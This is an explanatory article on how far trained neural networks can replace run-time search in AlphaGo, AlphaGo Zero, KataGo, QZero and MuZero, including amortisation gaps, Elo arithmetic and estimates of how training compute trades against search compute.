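# How much search a learned policy can replace, and how training compute trades against thinking at run time

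## Search, learned policies and the question of replacing one with the other

A program that chooses moves, actions or answers can search at run time, examining possible continuations or candidate answers and picking the best it finds. It can also rely on training, a long computation done beforehand that sets the weights of a neural network, which then answers almost at once. Most strong game-playing programs do both, as do language models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Over the past decade, researchers have measured in several domains how much extra training can make up for less search, and the reverse.

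Search can choose a different move from the one a learned policy rates most likely. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and players still study AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. A program that imitated human experts and always chose the most likely move would have played elsewhere. AlphaGo did contain a network that imitated human experts, but it also searched, and the search settled on move 37.

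### Networks and trees

A policy network maps a situation to probabilities over actions. In Go, it takes the board and returns a probability for each legal move. A value network takes the same board and returns the expected result of the game as a single number. Running an input through a network once is called a forward pass, which took AlphaGo's policy network about 3 milliseconds. A trained policy network that plays directly from its move probabilities, without search, is called the raw network.

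AlphaGo's policy network was strong even without search. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. Then they had it play earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights towards the moves that won. Without search, it beat Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, in 85% of games, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move. An earlier network from another group, trained only to predict human moves, had won 11% of its games against Pachi. Pachi played no better than a good amateur, though. With search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against a field that included Pachi and the best commercial programs.

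Go allows about 250 moves a turn and lasts about 150 turns (chess: 35 and 80), so no program can write out every line of play. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, grows only a small part of the tree of continuations. It works by simulations, each of which is one pass down the tree and back, in four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already examined. At each position it takes the move with the largest Q + u, where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N counts how often the search has tried it.
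2. Expansion. On reaching the edge of the tree, the program adds the new position and runs the policy network on it once, which gives P for each move from there.
3. Evaluation. The program estimates who stands to win from the new position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast game played out to the end, called a rollout.
4. Backup. The program carries that estimate back up the path, updating Q and N for every move on it.

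When the budget of simulations runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. (Terms vary: *Minibal* (2026), for one, reserves the word "simulation" for the third step.)

The bonus lets a search find a move to which its own network gives almost no probability. Suppose one move has P = 0.5 and another has P = 0.0001, everything else being equal. The first move's bonus falls to the level of the second's only after the first has had about 5,000 visits, since 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001. A search of a few hundred simulations will therefore rarely try the second move. A much longer search will try it, and if the positions that follow score well, the move's Q rises and it gets more visits.

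Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaGo played better when P came from their earlier policy network than from the one they had improved by self-play, even though the improved network beat its predecessor in more than 80% of games when both played without search. They guessed that this was because human moves spread over several promising candidates, while self-play concentrates on one. A network's strength on its own is therefore a different quantity from its usefulness inside a search, and anyone comparing networks has to specify which they measured.

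Later programs simplified the design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a single network with two outputs, a policy and a value, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes. One simulation then takes about one forward pass, so the number of simulations is a convenient measure of search.

### Rating strength and counting compute

For games the usual scale of strength is Elo. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

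E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For d = 230, 10^(−0.575) is about 0.27 and E is about 0.79, so the stronger player should take 79% of the points. In Go, a 230-point gap is roughly one amateur rank. Solved for d, the formula gives the raw network a lead of about 300 points over Pachi, based on its 85% score. Only rating differences within one pool of opponents are meaningful, so a rating from an online server can't be compared directly with one from a laboratory tournament.

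Train-time compute is the computation used to produce a model, and test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation used for each decision once the model exists. They differ by many orders of magnitude. For example, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine of the time, spend 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, which would take about 8,864 days if done one move after another. They then trained networks on the resulting scores for 10 million steps of 4,096 examples, or about 41 billion examples in all. Such a network evaluates about 30 legal moves to choose one, so training processed over a billion times as many examples as the network evaluates for one decision.

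Training a network to replace search saves compute only over many decisions. If training takes T units of compute, and each decision takes s units with search and n with the network, the network uses less compute overall after T/(s − n) decisions. In the chess project, the labels alone took as much engine time as analysing half a billion positions at 1.5 seconds each, so even a network that needed no compute to run would have to replace half a billion such searches to make up for them. Ruoss and colleagues set efficiency aside because they wanted to know how much of the engine's search a network could absorb.

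The exchange rate between train-time and test-time compute is the amount of test-time compute that a given increase in train-time compute saves at equal performance. For example, if ten times the training compute let a program keep its rating with 100 simulations a move instead of 1,000, a tenfold increase in train-time compute would reduce test-time compute by a factor of ten.

The same accounting applies to language models, with different units. They produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), using one forward pass for each. A one-pass answer comes from a single forward pass with no intermediate text. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers measure its length in reasoning tokens, and 2,000 of them take about 2,000 passes. These passes must run in order because each one takes the previous token as input. The serial depth of a computation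 is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A single pass has a fixed serial depth, set by the number of layers, and widening the network does not increase it.

### Amortisation and the amortisation gap

Amortising a computation means doing it once, in training, so that it need not be repeated for each new case. The idea entered machine learning through statistics, where the repeated computation is inference, or working out probable causes from observations. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used computation in advance to make a wide range of later queries fast. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) then asked whether people do something similar. Standard inference algorithms are "memoryless", meaning that they need as much computation to answer a question the second time as the first. Gershman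 and Goodman gave 146 people puzzles about which officers in a chain of command had taken bribes. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the simple question predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when the simple one came first. The correlation is weak, and reusing one stored answer is a more modest ability than a network's generalisation to positions it has never seen.

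Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form. Each case x comes with an objective f(y; x), which scores a candidate answer y, and the best answer is

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x).

A conventional solver carries out that minimisation from scratch for every x. An amortised method trains a network ŷ(x) to land close to y*(x) for cases drawn from some distribution. In chess, x would be the position, y the move and f the expected loss from playing it. Amos confines the tutorial to continuous answers such as motor torques. The definition also covers discrete moves, but the training methods are harder to apply to them because they often need derivatives. The network can be trained on cases solved in advance, with a penalty for its distance from the solutions, or trained to minimise f(ŷ(x); x) directly, which requires no solutions. In one example, with a batch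 of 1,024 images, the network took 0.4 milliseconds to reach the same quality that a standard optimiser reached in about 8 seconds, a speed-up Amos puts at 25,000 times.

Amos writes that amortisation helps most when a solver can already handle each case, the cases are similar and a slightly wrong answer does little harm. Amos adds that the network usually cannot match the solver on tasks that demand high accuracy.

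The amortisation gap is the loss from answering every case with one shared network instead of optimising for each case separately. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured it in a setting where per-case optimisation is affordable. A variational autoencoder models images as the product of a few hidden variables, and for each image an encoder network must guess a probability distribution over those variables. Write L[q] for the score of the encoder's guess, L[q*] for the score of the best guess of the same simple shape, found by running an optimiser on that one image, and log p(x) for the ceiling that a guess of any shape could reach. Then

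log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The term log p(x) − L[q*] is the approximation gap, the loss from restricting guesses to a simple shape. The term L[q*] − L[q] is the amortisation gap, the loss from the encoder. The two gaps were about equal on images of handwritten digits, at 1.43 and 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability). They were 3.06 and 4.22 on pictures of clothing, and 14.75 and 37.47 on small colour photographs, though the last pair comes from only 100 photographs. The encoder accounted for a larger share of the loss on harder data.

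Some of that measured loss comes from the limits of the network rather than from sharing itself. A network may be too small to represent the mapping from cases to answers. When Cremer and colleagues enlarged the encoder, the amortisation gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on clothing. A network's design can impose the same limit at any size. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) examines an encoder that averages its n data points into one summary. When the summary also kept products of features, the gap shrank roughly as n^(−1.75) instead of n^(−0.81).

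Too little training is a separate problem, which *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) divides into having too few examples and having an optimiser that fails to find good weights. More data or more training steps should fix it without any change to the network.

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out when the remaining amortization gap closes. The network must be expressive enough, and two identical inputs must never need different answers. If they do, no function of the input can be right for both, however large the network or long the training. They showed that the gap stays open for some models, such as the hidden Markov model (a sequence driven by an unseen state that can change at each step). The same problem arises on a small scale in chess. A game can be drawn if one position occurs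 three times, but the networks of Ruoss and colleagues see only the current board, so the same input can call for different moves depending on what came before. Adding the game's history to the input solves this.

In chess and Go nobody can compute y*(x), so researchers compare the raw network with a strong search. The gap they report depends on that search and its budget, and a bigger budget can widen the gap even when the network stays the same.

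### Distillation and iterated amplification

Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger system, as with the chess networks trained on Stockfish's scores. The method needs a strong teacher to begin with, and Ruoss and colleagues think it unlikely that a student trained this way will outdo its teacher by much. AlphaZero avoids these limits by using the student network to build the teacher. The network guides a search that plays better than the network alone. The network then trains on the moves played and the results of the games, and the improved network guides a stronger search.

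Iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI, extends that loop beyond games. The proposal is to amplify a fast model by giving it more time, more copies of itself or a search procedure, so that it performs better than it would alone, then train a new fast model to imitate the amplified system, and repeat. Each round can keep only the part of the amplified system's deliberation that the new model learns. If much of that deliberation cannot be compressed into a quick answer, the next amplified system starts from a weaker base than the proposal assumes.

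### How much search "without search" leaves in

Researchers use the phrase "without search" for quite different amounts of computation. Ruoss and colleagues ran AlphaZero in three ways in a tournament against other chess engines, and its rating depended heavily on which one they used.

| What AlphaZero runs for each move | Network evaluations | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output, likeliest move | 1 | 1777 |
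| Value output on each position one move ahead | about 30 | 1992 |
| MCTS with 400 simulations | about 400 | 2470 |

By the Elo formula, the version that looks one move ahead by evaluating every legal move should take about 78% of the points against the single-pass version, and the full search should take about 94% against the one-move version. Ruoss and colleagues count both of the weaker versions as searchless. On a strict definition, the one-move version already does a very shallow search, since it examines each candidate before choosing. A claim that a network "plays without search" can refer to either version.

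The same grade explains an odd move in one of their games. The smallest of their main networks, playing White against a human, could force mate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another, and it chose the slower one. Its training labels marked every forced mate as a certain win, so both checks fell into the top category. The network also had nothing to keep it to the same plan on the next turn, and Ruoss and colleagues warn that such a player can keep switching between winning plans and fail to win.

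For language models, a one-pass answer corresponds to the top row of the table. Sampling many answers and keeping the best is search in the ordinary sense. A chain of thought has no exact counterpart in the table because it is a single sequence of text with no tree. The model can still try and discard candidates within it, and every token counts as test-time compute.

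## Go: AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off

Search can make a program play better without changing anything it has learned. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, measured this effect in backgammon two decades before AlphaGo Zero. They added the same search to several base players, ranging from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon, a neural network that had learned through self-play to play at a strong advanced level. For each legal move (about 20 in a typical position), the search continued the game many times with random dice rolls, using the base player to choose moves for both sides. It then took the move with the best average result. Choosing one move this way could take a million decisions by the base player.

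Tesauro and Galperin graded the players on about 800 test positions in which TD-Gammon had already played out every legal move. A player's loss is the number of points per game it gives up on an average decision.

| Base player | Loss alone | Loss with search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Linear network, board only | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Linear network, a few extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 |
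| Network with 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 |

Playing games out to the end took too long with the last two networks, so the search stopped after 11 or 7 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position. The last row probably overstates the benefit of search, since TD-Gammon also supplied the grades. Even so, stronger base players tended to gain proportionally more.

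The same experiment shows that training can substitute for search. In full games, the simplest linear network with search came out level with TD-Gammon looking only one move ahead (−0.01 points a game, with an error of about 0.02). The searching player took 5 seconds a move on 32 processors, or 160 processor-seconds. The linear network alone took 0.2 milliseconds, and networks like TD-Gammon took at least 100 times as long, so 20 milliseconds or more. TD-Gammon therefore reached the same strength with up to 8,000 times less computation per move, in exchange for computation done earlier in self-play. Tesauro and Galperin also proposed, as a next step, training the base player on the results of its own search.

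AlphaGo's 2016 policy network, which beat Pachi in 85% of games without searching, was the first sign that the same trade could work in Go. Its inputs did include the results of a little search, though. A ladder is a forced chase, one stone at a time, that can run across the whole board. Before the network saw a position, a small hand-written routine worked out the ladders and marked on two maps where they would succeed or fail. On Silver and colleagues' rating scale, the policy network trained on human moves reached 1,517 without search, and the full program on a single machine reached 2,890.

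A policy network that plays better without search can make the full program weaker when thinking time is fixed. One version of AlphaGo's policy network was wider than the standard one and averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it beat the standard network in 69% of games. Inside AlphaGo's search it won 5%, presumably because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5 and the search covered far fewer positions.

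### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, trains its network on its own searches. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started from random weights and used no human games. The network's only inputs were the stones on the board, the recent moves and whose turn it was. As in AlphaZero, a single network returns move probabilities p and a value v, here between −1 and 1, for each position s. Training then repeats five steps.

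1. Search. At each position of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation picks its moves as AlphaGo's did, by the largest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), with the bonus written out in full as

   U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

   Here k is a constant. The square root grows with the total number of visits, so a neglected move eventually gets another try. There are no rollouts, so Q averages only the network's own values.
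2. Turn the visits into a policy. The search returns a probability π_a for each move, proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ). For the first 30 moves τ is 1, so the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that τ is close to 0 and it plays the most visited move.
3. Finish the game and score it. Every position gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
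4. Train the network on positions from the last 500,000 games to reduce the loss

   l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

5. Test the new network. If it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far, with both searching, it takes over and plays the next 25,000 games.

The first term of the loss pulls the value towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. Suppose the search gave 80% of its visits to a move that the network rated at 10%. That move contributes −0.8 × ln 0.1 = 1.84 to the loss. If the network raised its probability to 80%, the contribution would fall to 0.18. The third term discourages large weights θ.

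Almost all the compute in this loop goes into search. In the longer of two runs, which lasted 40 days, the program played 29 million games. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is roughly 7 trillion network evaluations. The weight updates used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion positions in total. Even if learning from a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, search used over 99% of the total. The raw network is therefore the product of a very large amount of search done during training.

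### Why search improves the policy

Suppose Q were the exact expected result of each move if both players then followed the current policy. Shifting probability towards moves with a higher Q would then never weaken play against an opponent who kept to the old policy. The backgammon rollouts work like this. The argument is less direct for AlphaGo Zero, because its network learns from visit counts, which a hand-made formula produces.

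Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed what the counts amount to. As proportions, they approximate the distribution y over moves that maximises

Σ_a Q(a)·y(a) − λ·KL(p, y), with λ = k√N / (|A| + N).

Here N is the number of simulations, |A| is the number of legal moves, and KL(p, y) = Σ_a p(a)·log(p(a)/y(a)) measures how far y has moved from the network's own probabilities p. The search looks for moves with good results but pays a penalty for leaving the network's advice, and the penalty shrinks as simulations accumulate. The maximum has a closed form,

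y(a) = λ·p(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take three moves and set k = 1. The network prefers move A, but move C leads to better positions.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Q from the search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | |
| y after 9 simulations | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
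| y after 1,600 simulations | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

With 9 simulations, λ is 3/12 = 0.25 and α is 0.8, so move C gets 0.25 × 0.1/(0.8 − 0.7) = 0.25. Applying the selection rule by hand for nine simulations, with Q held fixed, gives 5, 2 and 2 visits. Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the counts 6, 3 and 3 out of 12, exactly the proportions in the table. A search this short would still play A. With 1,600 simulations, λ is about 0.025 and nearly all the probability goes to C. Training on the 1,600-simulation row teaches the network to prefer C without searching, and the next search from a similar position starts with that preference.

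The formula also shows why the target is an improvement. The penalty is zero when y equals p, so the best y can't have a lower average Q than the network's own policy. That guarantee depends on how accurate Q is. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program on a sabbatical, called improvement by search a heuristic that works in practice. Jang's example of failure is a program that resigns so many lost games that its training data no longer contains finished ones. Its value estimates for late positions become inaccurate, the errors spread up the search tree, and the search recommends worse moves than the policy it started from. AlphaGo Zero played a tenth of its self-play games to the end to check how many it would have resigned but could have won.

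Too few simulations cause a different problem, because a move that is never visited can't gain probability and a handful of visits can express only coarse proportions. Grill and colleagues tested this with a scaled-down MuZero (a later relative of AlphaGo Zero that learns its own model of the game) on the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations a move, training on the exact y instead of visit counts produced most of a large gain. With 50, it made no noticeable difference. Go has 362 possible moves including the pass, so AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations average fewer than five per move on an empty board, and the search relies on the network to rule out most moves.

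### What the raw network scored

After the 40-day run, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues held a tournament with 5 seconds of thinking time per move. They entered the raw network alongside other AlphaGo versions, which all used search and ran on GPUs or TPUs (Google's AI chips).

| Player | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
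| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | one forward pass per move | 3,055 |

The raw network came within 90 Elo points of the 2015 system, which gives it an expected score of about 37% against that system. It was also 165 points ahead of the single-machine AlphaGo of 2016, and both of those programs used search. After two years of better training, a single forward pass was nearly as strong as the 2015 system running on 176 GPUs. Jang describes this as the network taking over the work of the big machine, with search always adding some strength on top.

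Search added 1,373 Elo points to the policy network in the 2016 single-machine AlphaGo and 2,130 in AlphaGo Zero. The two searches differed in design and hardware, so the comparison is loose, but it goes against the idea that search adds less when the network is better. The better network also guided the search and evaluated its positions, so each simulation was more useful.

Ladders may be hard to read in one pass through the network. Human beginners learn them early, but AlphaGo Zero, which no longer received the ladder maps as input, learned to read them much later in training than it learned many subtler ideas. Reading a ladder means following a long forced sequence move by move, and the larger network had about 80 layers for all the computation in a pass.

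### How far to trust a gap of 2,130 points

Under the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(2130/400)), or about one win in 211,000 games. This is impractical to check by playing, because if games last 150 moves and the stronger side takes 5 seconds for each of its 75, the raw network would need about two and a half years of continuous play to expect a single win.

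The number comes instead from a chain of smaller comparisons, some of them weak. The formula works well when the gap is modest. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master corresponds to 87 wins in 100, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 in a separate match with two hours a side. But AlphaGo Lee is 1,119 points below Master, which corresponds to one win in about 630, and the table has no player between them. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over Lee fits the listed gap of 1,446 points, but it would also be unsurprising if the gap were 800, since a player who wins one game in a hundred still loses a hundred in a row 37% of the time. When one side wins every game, the results set a minimum for the gap but no maximum, so the number depends on the assumptions of the statistical fit.

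Another problem is that self-play makes ratings unrealistically high, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, who included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. Those matches anchor the lower half of the table, but the fit includes no human games above about 3,700. The searching program would almost certainly beat its own raw network nearly every time, but it is riskier to treat the 2,130-point gap between them as a precise quantity and divide it by something.

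### Brown's estimate

The best-known estimate of the gap's equivalent in training compute comes from Noam Brown, who had built programs that beat professional poker players. On joining OpenAI in July 2023, he said that search had improved AlphaGo Zero about as much as scaling up its training 100,000-fold would have. He took its rating to be roughly 3,000 without search and 5,200 with it.

A factor of 100,000 is 16.6 doublings, so the estimate credits each doubling of training with about 130 points. It assumes that this rate holds over all 16.6 doublings, far beyond any Go network anyone had trained, and that the network grows along with its training, since a network of fixed size would stop improving. It also takes the 2,200 points at face value. The answer is very sensitive to the rate. At 100 points a doubling, closing a gap of 2,130 points would take about 2.6 million times the training.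 At 200 points it would take about 1,600 times. The estimate is best read as "many orders of magnitude", since DeepMind did not publish raw-network ratings for a range of network sizes. (On Hex, a simpler board game, a researcher had by then trained networks of many sizes and measured such a rate directly.)

The estimate also gives a rate at which training can replace search. If the tournament machine searched as fast as in self-play, it ran about 20,000 simulations in 5 seconds. Brown's 100,000-fold increase in training would then replace a 20,000-fold increase in search, so ten times more training would cut the search needed at run time by a factor of about seven. All the doubts about the rate per doubling apply to this figure too.

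### KataGo at one visit

The strongest raw Go networks since then have come from KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu. By Jang's account, KataGo cut the compute needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a project that trains programs to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, puts one KataGo network, b40c256, at the level of a top-100 European professional when it plays without search. That network has 40 blocks of 256 channels, the same dimensions as AlphaGo Zero's larger network. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was also at professional level, with a rating of 3,055 on the 2017 scale, where the professional Fan Hui was rated 2,908. No games link the two networks, so it isn't possible to say how much the later training gained.

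KataGo's developers adopted a new design with 18 nested blocks in 2023 and then a larger one called b28. They compare networks at equal numbers of simulations, or visits, which is the fair way to compare players that search. These comparisons do not show how strong the newer networks are at a single visit, because a network that works better inside a search can be weaker on its own, as happened with AlphaGo in 2016.

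A network that plays at a professional level on average can still fail completely against some opponents. The project trained an adversary that won all of 1,000 games against KataGo's network without search. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. An earlier adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when it should have played on. That attack stopped working once KataGo searched even a little, but the project then trained adversaries against a version protected from it, and these found the ring strategy, which works even when KataGo searches a great deal. The difference makes sense if search corrects errors that show up within a few moves. Search relies on the network's evaluations at the edge of the tree, so if the network misjudges a whole kind of position, the error can remain after a long search.

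### QZero: training without search

Every raw network so far in Go's recent history had search somewhere behind it, if only in the human games or the ladder maps. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, removed search from training as well. Their program, QZero, has one network that outputs a value Q(s,a) for every move. It learns from stored self-play games. After a move a from position s leads to position s′, training moves Q(s,a) towards

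r − Σ_a′ π(a′|s′)·(Q(s′,a′) − β·log π(a′|s′)).

Here r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and π is the network's own policy, which gives higher probability to moves with higher Q. The opponent moves next, so a move is worth the negative of what the opponent can expect from the reply. The term with β (0.081 in their run) rewards the policy for spreading probability over several moves. The update uses only the position that actually came next, and the program never examines a sequence of moves it did not play.

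Training a network on its own estimates is unstable at the start, when the estimates are random. In three attempts the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. When Liu and Wang instead began by training it on final game results, all three runs got past the unstable start.

QZero trained on one machine with seven RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards for five months, or about 1,000 GPU-days. Liu and Wang changed the settings often in the first two months and kept them fixed for the last three. One card played the games and six trained the network, whereas AlphaZero, by Liu and Wang's count, used 5,000 TPUs to play and 64 to train. Without search, each move in self-play took one network evaluation instead of hundreds or more, so QZero needed a much smaller share of its hardware to play games.

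To judge its strength, they entered the raw network on an online platform where people play ranked games. It settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, which they convert to 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo without search, which they put at about 2,200. The 2016 ratings do not support that figure. The policy network alone was rated 1,517, and the entry nearest to 2,200 is 2,177, for a version that searched using both networks but no rollouts. The list omits AlphaGo's policy network after it was improved by self-play, but it won 80% of its games against the earlier one, which would put it around 1,760.

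QZero may well be stronger than AlphaGo's policy networks, but it is about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's raw network. Both comparisons use a rating converted from QZero's online rank, while the other networks' ratings come from a laboratory tournament. Liu and Wang don't name the online platform or give the number of games. They say the network was still improving steadily when they stopped training.

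These results leave open whether learning or search makes better use of the same compute. KataGo's first published run, which searched at every self-play move, took 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, roughly half the GPU-days QZero used. Playing with search, it became stronger than ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero that had used thousands of GPUs. That favours searching during training, but the GPUs differed, and KataGo's raw network from that run and QZero's have not been rated on a common scale.

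## MuZero: search that Atari barely needs and Go still does

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo are given the rules of Go, so every position in their search trees could occur in a real game. A program that plays a video game from the screen has no such rules to search with. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of the game and searches with it, so the search can rely on wrong predictions of what happens next.

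### Searching inside a learned model

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move in the tree, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced all of this with three learned functions in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

- The representation function h turns recent observations (the last 32 frames, in Atari) into a hidden state s⁰, which is a block of numbers.
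- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns action probabilities and a value: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

Each simulation goes down the tree as AlphaZero's does, then applies g and f once at the edge. To train the functions, the program picks a moment t in a recorded game, applies g five times along the actions actually taken, and reduces

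l = Σ_k [ l^p(π_(t+k), p^k) + l^v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l^r(u_(t+k), r^k) ] + c‖θ‖².

Here π is the policy that the search produced at that moment, z is the return that followed and u is the reward. The first two terms and the last serve the same purpose as in AlphaGo Zero's loss. The formula does not require the hidden state to describe the board or the screen, as long as it leads to good predictions.

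Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied what MuZero imagines during search by training small MuZero programs with an extra network that turned hidden states back into boards or screens. In one Gomoku (five in a row) search tree, White completed a row after Black had already won. The value estimate still counted the game as a win for Black, and such estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The decoded boards in Go and Gomoku were good for a few imagined moves and blurry after 20. Atari screens were worse, and in Breakout the decoder failed to reproduce the ball even with no imagined steps.

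### More search for a finished network

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for Go with 800 simulations a move, or about 0.1 seconds, and then gave the finished program more time. It gained as much from searches of up to 10 seconds as AlphaZero did with the real rules. According to DeepMind's later summary, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), going from 0.1 to 50 seconds a move added more than 1,000 Elo, an average of at least 110 points for each of about nine doublings of search time.

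Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Atari with 50 simulations per action, then varied the number after training. The average score over all 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off and then fell a little. MuZero still did well with a single simulation, which means playing from the policy alone. The researchers suggested that the policy had absorbed the benefit of search by the end of training.

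The average curve is a poor guide to a typical Atari game because scores vary so widely. The benchmark scores each game so that random play gets 0% and a human tester 100%, and MuZero's scores range from about −100% in Skiing, where it did worse than random play, to more than 28,000%. Three games (Time Pilot, Assault and Krull) supply over a quarter of the total. In a separate test on Ms Pacman, the policy absorbed much of the benefit of search but not all of it, since search still beat the raw policy throughout training. Some gap has to remain, because a policy trained to imitate a search can improve only while the two differ.

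### What each use of search is worth

MuZero uses search to supply the training targets π, to pick actions during training (which determines the situations the program learns from), and to pick actions at test time. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed these uses separately in eight environments: the Atari games Ms Pacman and Hero, three simulated control tasks, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board.

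In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero. None of the three versions shown searches at test time.

| Environment | Search sets targets and picks training actions | Search sets targets only | Search picks training actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| Cheetah (run) | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Humanoid (stand) | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
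| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Ms Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

A baseline that did neither reached a median of 46.7. It still looked one step ahead in the learned model to set its targets, so search probably contributes more to training than the experiment shows. Removing search only at test time lowered the score by about a tenth at the median and saved up to 50 network evaluations per action in most of the environments.

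Removing search hurt MuZero much more in Go. Against Pachi, which ran 10,000 simulations a move, MuZero won 72% of games with 150 simulations and 40% with its policy alone, a drop of about 235 points by the Elo formula. The Sokoban score of 88.1 understates the loss, because the share of puzzles solved fell from 97% to 85%, so failures rose fivefold.

The search that trains a good policy can be quite shallow. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps, the raw policy was still reasonable, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees were reliably better in Go but made the policy worse in Minipacman.

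### Search as teacher and search as tool

Search can help train the network, by producing the targets or games it learns from, and it can also be run for each decision after training. These two uses are easy to confuse in AlphaGo Zero's training loop, where a single search both chooses the move and provides a training target for the position.

In a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, some searches serve only to train the network. The program searches positions from old games again with its latest network, which provides fresh policy targets for 80% of its updates but can't change the moves already played. With 200 million frames of experience per game, this variant reached a median of 731% of the human score, against 431% for the best earlier program that learned without a model. Schrittwieser and colleagues also changed several other settings, so fresh targets may not account for the whole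 gain.

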